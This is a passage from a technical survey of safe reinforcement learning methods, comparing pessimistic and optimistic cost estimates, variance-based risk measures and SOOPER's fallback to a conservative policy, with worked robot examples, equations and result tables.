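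### What is proved and what is approximate

Bayes' rule and Cantelli's inequality are exact, but RCRL feeds Cantelli's inequality an approximate mean and variance. Suppose the robot stands on a slippery spot where, at each step, it either stays or falls with an unknown probability $p$. Its risk over two steps is $2p - p^2$. If the belief starts with a count of 4 for staying and 1 for falling, RCRL puts the average probability of 0.2 into this formula and gets 0.36. The true mean risk under the belief is 0.33, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. RCRL also estimates the variance at 0.068 instead of 0.056. Both errors make the bound more cautious here. At 90 per cent confidence the bound is 1.14, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

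Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, and that the error divided by $\sqrt{\bar V}$ approaches a standard normal distribution. The proof assumes that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. A filter is meant to prevent this, so the theorem doesn't cover actions that the agent keeps refusing. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of failures in a finite run.

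The 90 per cent also describes the robot's belief, which may be wrong. If the robot starts with the strong prior and the true chance of a fall is 10 per cent, its first bound of 0.04 is false. After 100 trips and ten falls, it still expects to fall only 5.5 per cent of the time. A confident prior is therefore dangerous if the designer is wrong about the environment, whereas a uniform prior mostly slows the robot down.

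### Assuming the worst about cost

RCRL adds its margin to the estimated risk, so uncertainty counts against an action. C-UCRL, which Zheng and Ratliff introduced in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for average cost in 2020. It replaces each measured cost $\hat c(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \min\left\{\hat c(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(SA(m+1)\pi^2 t^3 / 3\delta\big)}{2N(s,a)}},\; 1\right\}$$

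where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is now the number of cost limits, $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried the action, and $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. C-UCRL adds the same margin to the estimated rewards, so the agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In each episode it first follows a safe baseline policy for a fixed number of steps. It then computes the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic average cost is within the limits, and follows that policy for a stretch that gets longer every episode.

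With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds hold together, in which case every policy the agent computes respects the limits. Unlike RCRL's theorem, this guarantee covers the whole of learning, but it applies only to the long-run average cost, not to single accidents.

The drawback is a slow start. One of Zheng and Ratliff's tests has three states, and the agent can either stay, at no cost, or move, which brings both reward and cost. The average cost must stay below 0.2, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Their baseline policy stays 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 steps of this baseline, the formula still gives a bound of about 0.22 on the cost of staying, so even a policy that never moves would appear to break the limit. The agent has to follow the baseline for about 1,300 steps before it can use any other policy.

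After that, C-UCRL learned the best permitted policy, which moves only some of the time, without exceeding the limit. Zheng and Ratliff also tested a standard optimistic learner with a penalty on cost. With a penalty weight of 1.9 it exceeded the limit, and with 2.1 it stayed in one state forever. No fixed weight produces the right mixture, for the same reason that no fixed penalty per fall worked in the robot's constrained problem.

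The reward that C-UCRL gives up relative to the best permitted policy grows at most like $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms. The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. Zheng and Ratliff expect C-UCRL to need much more data than methods that ignore safety while learning. C-UCRL also needs the true transition probabilities and a baseline policy that occasionally tries every action while staying within the limits. For its comparison of algorithms, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a version that also estimates the transition probabilities.

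A pessimistic filter isn't always safer. Brorholt and colleagues compute a filter from intervals for the transition probabilities, which the agent narrows as it learns. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a pessimistic filter blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, the pessimistic filter did not lead to safer final policies. The agent found a mediocre route early, its data made that route look safer than the ones it hadn't explored, and the filter then kept it there. This is the same problem as with the cell on the bridge. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves, 5 per cent of the total, bypass the filter, which brings back some of the danger the filter was meant to remove.

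### Assuming the best about cost

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), by McCarthy and colleagues, goes further by steering the agent toward uncertainty. It trains several critics to estimate the cost of an action and uses the spread of their estimates as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. During exploration, it subtracts a multiple of this spread from the average cost estimate and adds a multiple of the corresponding spread to the reward.

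Suppose two critics estimate an action's cost at 4 and 8, and the limit is 5. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. With a multiple of 1, ORAC subtracts one standard deviation from the average and uses a cost of 4, which is within the limit, while a pessimistic method adds it and uses 8. The estimate also affects how much weight cost gets in choosing the direction of exploration. If the learned penalty weight is 1, ORAC subtracts the 1 unit by which its estimate falls below the limit, so cost gets no weight. The pessimistic estimate is 3 over the limit, so the same rule would give cost a weight of 4.

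ORAC uses the optimistic estimates only to pick the actions it tries, shifting each a limited distance from the action the learned policy would take. The learned policy remains risk-averse, and the shift shrinks to zero by the end of training.

To show the benefit of this, McCarthy and colleagues adapted a maze from earlier research on risk-averse learning by adding a cost to each path. A short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a longer path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5. When a guard appears in 15 per cent of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so a learner that only has to keep its average cost within the limit takes it. A risk-averse learner that cares about the worst 5 per cent of episodes should take the long path. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), the risk-averse method that ORAC extends, learned to take the long path in 60 per cent of its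 runs, and ORAC learned to in all of its runs. With the guard present in only 10 per cent of episodes, WCSAC succeeded in 30 per cent of runs and ORAC in 80 per cent. In the failed runs that McCarthy and colleagues illustrate, WCSAC took neither path, which they attribute to its overestimating the cost of the long one.

The gains elsewhere are smaller. In a robot navigation task with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, that average was 9.6 for ORAC's policies and 11.9 for WCSAC's, but the results varied between runs by more than this difference. The rewards were nearly equal. Both methods exceeded the limit on a stricter measure covering the worst quarter of episodes. In a simulation of building energy use, ORAC earned about 8 per cent more reward than WCSAC and stayed within its limit.

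These are the costs of finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also counts accidents during training, in simulated driving. It compares ORAC's exploration rule with CAL, which estimates cost conservatively and does not explore optimistically, and with the paper's own method, COX-Q. It gives ORAC the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

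| Scenario | Training accidents: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Collisions in 2,000 test drives: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

ORAC had between two and five times as many accidents as CAL during training, but fewer collisions afterwards. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC's car failed to finish within the time limit in 887 of the 2,000 test drives, which makes that result less impressive. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario.

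Optimism also has theoretical support. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves that with optimistic estimates of the cost limits, the total constraint violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but the total can keep growing. If the total grew like the square root of the number of episodes, it would reach 100 units after ten thousand episodes and 1,000 after a million.

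COX-Q is designed to keep the benefit of optimism while limiting accidents. When the estimated cost is over the limit, it explores only in directions that should both raise reward and lower cost. It also shortens any exploratory step that would push the average cost estimate over the limit. In the driving test, training accidents were close to CAL's in two of three scenarios, with fewer collisions after training.

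The safeguard depends on the cost estimates, however. In navigation tasks where costs are rare, Li and colleagues found that the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agent exceeded its limit whether or not it used the safeguard.

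## Variance as a measure of risk: what tests and proofs show

ORAC treats disagreement between its critics as uncertainty that more trials would reduce. The variance penalty in the delivery robot example depends on the gap between a normal trip and a fall, which stays the same however often the robot drives. Researchers call both quantities variance, so readers can't tell from a name such as VB-RSE which one a method uses.

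### Three quantities called variance

On the short route, the robot earns 10 on 95 per cent of trips and −10 on the other 5 per cent. At least three variances can be calculated for this route.

| Variance of | Value for the short route | Kind of uncertainty | Effect of more trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of a single trip | 19 | Aleatoric | None |
| The average reward over $n$ trips, as an estimate of the route's value | $19/n$, or 0.95 after 20 trips | Epistemic | Shrinks toward zero |
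| The route's value across the models the robot considers possible | 0.64 in the example below | Epistemic | Shrinks toward zero if the trips can tell the models apart |

The variance of an estimate doesn't always shrink toward zero with more data. If a learner averages all $n$ of its trips on the short route, the variance of its estimate is $19/n$. Q-learning with a fixed step size $\alpha$ gives recent trips more weight, so the variance levels off at $19\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Even after a million trips, part of the fluctuation in the learned value therefore comes from noise in the environment.

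Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) study the variance of a policy's value across models in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. As in RCRL, the agent holds a belief over possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a 1 per cent and a 9 per cent chance of a fall. The short route is worth 9.8 under the first model and 8.2 under the second, so the variance is 0.64.

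The same figure comes from a subtraction. In the average model, where the chance of a fall is 5 per cent, the reward has a variance of 19. The two models have reward variances of 3.96 and 32.76, which average 18.36. The difference, 0.64, is the part of the variance that comes from not knowing which model is right. Luis and colleagues apply this subtraction at every state:

$$u(s) = \text{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\text{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,p}\big[V^{p}(s')\big]\Big]$$

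Here $\bar p$ is the average model, $V^p$ is the policy's value under model $p$, and $\bar V$ is the average of those values. A recursive equation, similar to the one for ordinary values, adds up $u$ over the future states. Luis and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the variance of the policy's value, whereas earlier equations of this type gave only an upper bound. The proof assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that its beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent. The proof also takes these beliefs as given, so a hazard that every model leaves out adds nothing to the variance.

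### Bandits that prefer steady rewards

Sani and colleagues use the variance of single rewards. One of their motivating examples is a clinical trial in which the treatment with the best average result varies so much that some patients suffer side effects. A doctor might prefer a treatment that works a little less well but more consistently. Their agent looks for the action with the smallest mean-variance,

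$$\text{MV}(a) = \sigma^2(a) - \rho\,\mu(a)$$

where $\mu(a)$ and $\sigma^2(a)$ are the mean and variance of the action's reward and $\rho$ is the tolerance for risk. At $\rho = 0$ the agent only wants steady rewards, and as $\rho$ grows it comes to care only about the average. This changes the optimisation criterion, as the variance penalty in the robot example does.

Their main algorithm, the mean-variance lower confidence bound (MV-LCB), picks the action with the smallest value of

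$$\widehat{\text{MV}}(a) - (5+\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of tries and $\delta$ sets the confidence. A lower bound sounds cautious, but smaller scores are better here, so the subtraction favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, point out that the rule behaves like an upper confidence bound on reward.

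In the robot example, let a fall count as 0, a normal short trip as 1 and a long trip as 0.9, since the theory requires rewards between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the mean-variance is −0.4275 for the short route and −0.45 for the long one, so the long route is better. Suppose the robot makes $n = 10{,}000$ trips with $\delta = 1/n^2$, as Sani and colleagues do for their bound on expected regret. After 5,000 trips on each route, the margin is still 0.24, about ten times the difference between the two mean-variances. By the formula, the robot takes the short route about 4,500 times and falls more than 200 times, although its criterion ranks the long route first.

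Sani and colleagues measure regret as the difference between the mean-variance of all the rewards the agent received and that of the best single action. When the actions' mean-variances clearly differ, MV-LCB's regret shrinks roughly like $\ln^2 n / n$ over $n$ rounds. It may not shrink at all when two actions have the same mean-variance but different means. For example, when $\rho = 0$, only variance counts, so MV-LCB equally uses an action that always gives a reward of 0.9 and one that always gives 0.3. The agent's rewards then have a variance of 0.09, however long it runs, although each action has a variance of zero. Sani and colleagues call this added variance the exploration risk. The ordinary bandit problem has no equivalent, because switching between two equally good actions adds no regret there.

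Their second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this problem by trying every action equally often for a set period and then using only the one with the best score. For two routes and 10,000 trips, their theorem sets this period at 80 trips per route. The robot falls four times on average during that period, but it has about a 23 per cent chance of falling at most twice. The short route then has the better measured score, and the robot takes it for the remaining 9,840 trips. ExpExp's expected regret shrinks on every problem, but only like $n^{-1/3}$.

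Galichet and colleagues designed their Multi-Armed Risk-Aware Bandit (MARAB) for settings such as energy management, where an unlucky trial can be very expensive. It ranks actions by conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rewards, and picks the action with the largest value of

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}(a) - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\lceil \alpha t\rceil}{\lceil \alpha\, n(a)\rceil}}$$

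at round $t$, where $C$ is a constant. Larger scores are better in this formula, so subtracting the margin makes the agent pessimistic about actions it has rarely tried.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a route's estimate during its first twenty trips is its worst reward so far. The robot begins with the short route, which gives more reward, and has a 64 per cent chance of falling within twenty trips. If it falls, that route's estimate drops to the lowest possible reward and the robot takes the long route from then on, so it falls once, compared with more than 200 times under MV-LCB. Galichet and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments on artificial problems, where MARAB tried the actions whose low outcomes were worst less often than MV-LCB and ordinary UCB did, but had moderately higher regret than UCB.

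MARAB has no bonus that brings the agent back to an action after a bad start, so one unlucky result can rule out a good action for good. The theory covers only a limiting case called MIN, which picks the action whose worst reward so far is highest. Galichet and colleagues prove that MIN's regret grows logarithmically if the action with the best average also has the best worst case. This assumption removes the conflict between reward and safety that makes a risk-averse agent necessary.

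### Variance as a bonus and as a penalty

MV-LCB penalises variance, but other methods reward it. Xi and Sukthankar (2020), in *Leveraging the Variance of Return Sequences for Exploration Policy*, have the agent pick the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns that followed the action, with recent returns counting more, and $c$ is a positive constant. They argue that fluctuating returns are a sign that the value estimate is still changing, so the action deserves more trials.

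They tested the rule with Q-learning on balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent earned 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. In one version, they set the initial $\sigma$ to 5,000 for every action, which made the agent try everything early on. An ε-greedy learner generally reached similar scores eventually, but needed about ten times as many training episodes. A neural-network version also outperformed its baseline on a wide range of Atari games.

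Poles and carts move predictably, so the fluctuations in this test probably came mostly from learning. The delivery robot's returns fluctuate because of falls. Their standard deviation on the short route is about 4.4, so with $c = 0.5$ the route scores 11.2 against 8 for the long one, and the bonus never fades. If every short trip earned 3 points less, the route's average would drop to 6, but it would still score 8.2 and the robot would keep taking it. A bonus based on the variance of returns can therefore keep sending an agent toward a hazard even after the agent has learned everything about it.

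A bonus based on the variance across models disappears once the agent has enough data. Luis and colleagues use that variance in their algorithm, Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), in which a single parameter determines whether the agent seeks or avoids uncertainty. They recommend seeking it when rewards are rare and the agent has to search for them, and avoiding it when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because it cannot test its guesses about actions outside the data. In their experiments, QU-SAC performed better in both settings than methods that estimate uncertainty in other ways.

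In the example with two possible models, the standard deviation of the short route's value is 0.8. A robot that adds one standard deviation scores the route at 9.8, and one that subtracts 1.5 standard deviations scores it at 7.8 and takes the long route. The second robot then learns nothing more about the short route, just as the agent with the cap in the three-action example never learned about C. The sign of the term therefore determines both which risks the agent takes and whether it can find out that it was wrong.

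### Small variance, large risk

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), Geibel and Wysotzki measure risk by the probability of failure. They object to using variance because a policy's return can have a small variance even when the probability of failure is high.

Their test case is a feed tank with random inflows that supplies a distillation column. The reward depends on keeping the outflow close to a set rate, and the danger is that the tank's contents leave their permitted range. A policy that always releases the set rate gets the highest possible return every time, so its variance is zero and no variance penalty would lower its rank. But the policy ignores what is in the tank, so random inflows can push the contents out of range. García and Fernández repeated this objection to variance in 2012 when they introduced PI-SRL.

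Including the damage in the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10 points has a variance of 0.99, and an even chance of winning or losing 1 point has a variance of 1. A variance penalty treats these two gambles as almost equally risky, though only the first can cause a large loss.

The objection is weaker where the harm comes from the spread itself. Suppose a factory wants a measurement $X$ to equal a target $m$, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The expected loss is then

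$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-m)^2\big] = \text{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-m\big)^2$$

so in this case the variance is one of the two parts of the loss. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, make a similar argument for manufacturing. They say that engineers prefer a mean-variance goal because it corresponds to process variability, a quantity they already work with, whereas conditional value-at-risk describes only the worst outcomes.

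Their method also changes the criterion, by subtracting $\beta$ times a variance estimate from each action's value during updates. They first tested it on a 12 by 12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal. Rewards averaged zero everywhere else, but in a central region they were random. With Q-learning and $\beta = 0.1$, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. As in Gehring and Precup's test with slippery patches, the region to avoid was noisy but not harmful.

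The second test concerned the manufacture of superconducting wire. The agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage to achieve a high critical current, the most current the wire can carry without loss. Variation in the critical current leaves less of the wire within specification. Panda and colleagues fitted a simulator to 58,240 sensor readings from a production line and ran each setting with ten random seeds.

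| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Mean critical current (A) | Spread of critical current late in the run (A) | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the spread of the critical current fell by 74 per cent and its average fell by 6.3 per cent. A manufacturer that has to discard wire outside its specification might well accept that trade-off.

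Even in this task, which suits variance as a measure of risk, the setting with the least variance did not have the mildest bad runs. At $\beta = 0.001$, the spread of the current halved and the standard deviation of the return fell by a quarter, but the average of the worst tenth of returns didn't change. That average was highest at $\beta = 1$, where returns varied more than at $\beta = 0.01$.

Panda and colleagues also designed the simulator's noise, which grew as the heater settings approached their limits and when the agent changed them abruptly. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can find the low-noise region of a simulated process, but the real production line may have other sources of noise.

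Panda and colleagues measure variation in the agent's value estimates, not in the return. One version tracks how far each value estimate has varied around its own running average. The other trains ten extra value tables, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much they disagree. These tables start out identical, so they agree about an action the agent has never tried, and that action carries no penalty. Because both versions measure the estimates, they also respond to how much the agent still has to learn. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay within a fixed limit, so it would hold even if the variance estimate were inaccurate. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the policy the method converges to may differ from the one the true variance would produce.

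### Using variance for rewards but not for costs

In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) use variance to learn about rewards but not to estimate danger. Their algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), handles episodes of $H$ steps in which the average cost of every action must stay at or below a limit $\tau$, so a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another. An action is safe if it meets this limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. A low-cost action is therefore unsafe if it may lead to a state with no safe action.

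SVAE adds a bonus like UCB-V's to each action's estimated value. The bonus's variance term covers both the action's reward and the value of the next state. The bonus also includes a correction proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ tries, which remains even when the measured variance is zero.

For costs, SVAE uses a bound without any variance in it:

$$\underline{c}(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) - \sqrt{\frac{2\iota}{n(s,a)}}$$

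where $\hat c$ is the average cost so far and $\iota$ is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence. The agent removes an action once this lower bound exceeds $\tau$, or once the action has led to a state with no safe actions left.

Measured variance alone isn't enough to tell whether an action is safe. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.5. One action always costs 0.4, so it is safe. Another costs 0.4 two times in three and 1 otherwise, so its average cost is 0.6 and it is unsafe. After five tries, there is a 13 per cent chance that the unsafe action has cost 0.4 every time. Its record is then identical to the safe action's, with a variance of zero. A rule that may accept unsafe actions at most 5 per cent of the time needs eight results of 0.4 in a row before it can accept the safe action every time. If the 0.4 is raised to 0.49 for both actions,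 and the unsafe one costs 1 just often enough to average 0.51, the rule needs 75 results in a row.

From this argument, Zuo and colleagues derive a minimum margin. When the measured variance is zero, a valid test for accepting an action has to allow for an error of at least about

$$\frac{(1-\tau)\ln(1/\delta)}{4n}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the removal of actions, which is what SVAE does. An action that usually costs 0.6 may cost nothing one time in three, for an average of 0.4. Without a margin, the agent could remove this safe action after a few tries and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

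SVAE's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, Zuo and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{SAH\,\min\{\mathbb{V}_\Sigma,\,K\,\text{Var}^*\}} + S\sqrt{AH^3\,\min\{K,\,\mathcal{C}\}} + S^2AH^2$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $\text{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of the return under any safe policy, and $\mathbb{V}_\Sigma$ is the total variance the agent meets before its first unsafe action in each episode. $\mathcal{C}$ measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 adds 100 to $\mathcal{C}$, and one that exceeds it by 0.01 adds 10,000. An action that is cheap itself but leads to a dead end 1 per cent of the time adds a hundred times the difficulty of recognising the dead end.

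Safety limits can therefore make rewards easier to learn. If the robot may fall on at most 2 per cent of trips, the short route is forbidden and only the long route remains, which always earns 8. $\text{Var}^*$ is then zero and the first term of the bound vanishes. The second term remains because the robot still has to learn that the short route is forbidden. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid this term on every problem, even when the safe policies have no variance.

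SVAE's safety guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. The algorithm keeps every action that might still be safe, so it tries the unsafe ones until the data rule them out. The total by which its actions exceed the limit grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$, or only logarithmically if every violation exceeds the limit by some minimum amount. For the robot, with a million trips planned and 95 per cent confidence, $\iota$ is about 21. The robot falls on 5 per cent of short trips, which is 3 percentage points over the limit, so it rules out the short route after about 47,000 short trips and 2,300 falls.

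Using variance could reduce that number. The counterexample rules out bounds that rely on variance alone, but not bounds that add a correction proportional to $1/n$, as SVAE's own reward bonus does. The cost of a short trip, 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, has a variance of only 0.0475. With a UCB-V-type margin and the same $\iota$, the robot would remove the short route after about 5,600 trips and 280 falls. That is an eighth as many, but still far too many if a single fall could destroy the robot.

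## A conservative policy as prior knowledge in model-based learning

The robot in the last example falls hundreds of times before it rules out the short route, because it learns about danger only from its own trips. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy that already keeps within the limit. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), also learns a model of the environment. The agent tries actions that look rewarding or informative under the model, and the cautious policy takes over when the predicted cost gets too high.

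SOOPER solves a constrained Markov decision process with a budget $d$ on the expected discounted cost. The budget applies to every training episode and to the final policy, so it restricts both how the agent explores and which policy it can end up with.

### Where the cautious policy comes from

PI-SRL, the 2012 method that explores around a safe baseline, relied on a ready-made controller, while Wendl and colleagues train their own in a simulator or on recorded data.

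With a simulator, an engineer first sets a bound on how far its predictions can be from reality. The conservative policy must then meet the budget in every environment within that bound. With recorded data, the learner builds a model and penalises policies for going where there is little data. In one test, the recorded data contained 2 million steps. The guarantee applies only from the first episode after this preparation, so it doesn't cover any damage done while collecting the data.

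The agent also starts learning from a copy of the cautious policy. To test how much this matters, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious policy to steer a simulated robot to a goal of size 0.3, then shrank the goal to 0.15. SOOPER learned the harder task by adjusting this copy. An agent that learned from scratch and used the cautious policy only as a fallback didn't converge within the 200 training episodes. A third agent, which started from the copy but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback, kept within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

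### A model with a margin of error

The environment follows an unknown function $f$ with random noise added, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \omega_t$. After $n$ episodes, the agent has a best prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ about that prediction. It considers a function $\tilde f$ plausible if, for every state and action,

$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

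where $\beta_n$ sets the confidence. If the model predicts that a command will move the robot 0.50 metres, with $\sigma_n = 0.02$ and $\beta_n = 3$, the plausible distances run from 0.44 to 0.56 metres. More data narrows this range.

In the theory, the model is a Gaussian process, which computes $\sigma_n$ by formula. For larger tasks, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data and use the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as $\sigma_n$. They found these estimates reliable in their tests, although a mistake that all the networks share doesn't show up in $\sigma_n$.

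### The test that triggers the fallback

Before each action, the agent estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the cautious policy finish the episode. The safest estimate would use the worst plausible model, but searching through all of them is intractable. SOOPER instead computes the cost under the best prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

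Wendl and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the worst-case cost. With $c_{<t}$ for the discounted cost so far in the episode, the agent takes its own action if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Otherwise the cautious policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 4, and $\gamma^t$ is 0.8. The predicted cost of the action and everything after it is 5, and the uncertainty penalty adds 3. The total is $4 + 0.8 \times 8 = 10.4$, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the penalty for the same action might have fallen to 1. The total would then be 8.8, and the agent could take the action.

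The test works because it looks one step ahead. If the agent's last action passed, the estimate already included the cost of letting the cautious policy take over in the next state, so falling back there keeps the expected total cost within the budget. PI-SRL's baseline, by contrast, takes over only after the agent has reached an unfamiliar state. SOOPER's learned policy doesn't have to be safe by itself, and it can visit states the cautious policy would avoid, as long as enough budget is left to recover from them.

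The penalty that the proof requires is very large. Its weight is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the model's initial uncertainty. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 8,900. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 would then add nearly 9 to the cost of every step, and the agent would almost always fall back. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to choose. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, higher values kept the agent within the budget more reliably and lower values earned more reward.

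### Making the agent want to avoid the fallback

The agent improves its policy by practising in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A practice run ends when the conservative policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the lowest return that the conservative policy could earn from that state under any plausible model.

Suppose one plan earns 20 before the conservative policy takes over, and that policy would earn at least 30 from there. Ignoring discounting, the plan scores 50. It beats a plan that earns 40 without triggering the conservative policy, but loses to one that earns 60 without triggering it. The agent therefore learns to avoid the conservative policy only when doing so scores higher. If the final reward were zero instead of 30, the first plan would score 20, and the agent would wrongly prefer the plan worth 40. Earlier methods that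 ended runs in this way left the designer to tune the final reward.

Ending the runs also turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. When Wendl and colleagues let the runs continue instead, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and its costs stayed high in the cart-pole and simulated race car tasks. When triggering the fallback ended the run, the agent used it less as training went on.

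An agent that only maximised this reward might never gather the data that would show a better plan to be safe. SOOPER therefore adds two bonuses for visiting states where the model is uncertain:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + \big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the practice runs, including the final one. The first bonus encourages the agent to look for higher rewards. The second encourages it to enlarge the set of actions that pass the safety test, even where rewards look poor, and the square root makes this bonus fade more slowly over the episode. The same uncertainty therefore makes an action more attractive in the practice runs and less likely to pass the safety test.

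In the cart-pole task, small bonuses left the agent stuck among the policies it already knew to be safe, and large ones made it spend too many episodes exploring. Intermediate bonuses gave the lowest average loss.

### Guarantees and assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove two results, which hold with a probability that the designer chooses. The first is that the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. The second bounds the total reward that the agent loses over $N$ episodes, compared with the best permitted policy, at the order of

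$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}$$

$\Gamma$, the maximum information gain, measures how much there is to learn about the environment. It grows with the amount of data, and doubling $\Gamma$ multiplies the bound on the loss by about eleven. If $\Gamma$ were constant, the bound on the average loss per episode would halve with every fourfold increase in episodes. Because $\Gamma$ grows, the average loss is guaranteed to shrink to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. This is true of some common models of very smooth environments, for which $\Gamma$ grows like a power of the logarithm of $N$.

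The proofs need several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same spread everywhere.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits.
- The dynamics fit the chosen Gaussian process model, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The best permitted policy costs strictly less than the budget.
- The cautious policy meets the budget in every environment that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best permitted policy would.

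Like SafeOpt-MC, SOOPER relies on smoothness to learn about actions it hasn't taken, so its guarantees don't hold near a sudden drop such as a staircase.

The assumption about the cautious policy's cost is stronger than it looks, because a policy that meets the budget from the start of an episode can still incur too much cost if the agent switches to it halfway through. Suppose the budget is 10, and the best permitted policy incurs a cost of 6 in the first half and 3 in the second. If the cautious policy would incur 5 in the second half, the fallback test gives 11 at the midpoint, so the agent would have to fall back even if its model were perfect. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this case, in which SOOPER converges to the best policy that always leaves enough budget for the fallback.

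The budget limits only an average, so a designer who must prevent every collision would need a limit on individual states, which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work. They also assume that the system resets after each episode, so someone usually has to carry a real robot back to the start.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

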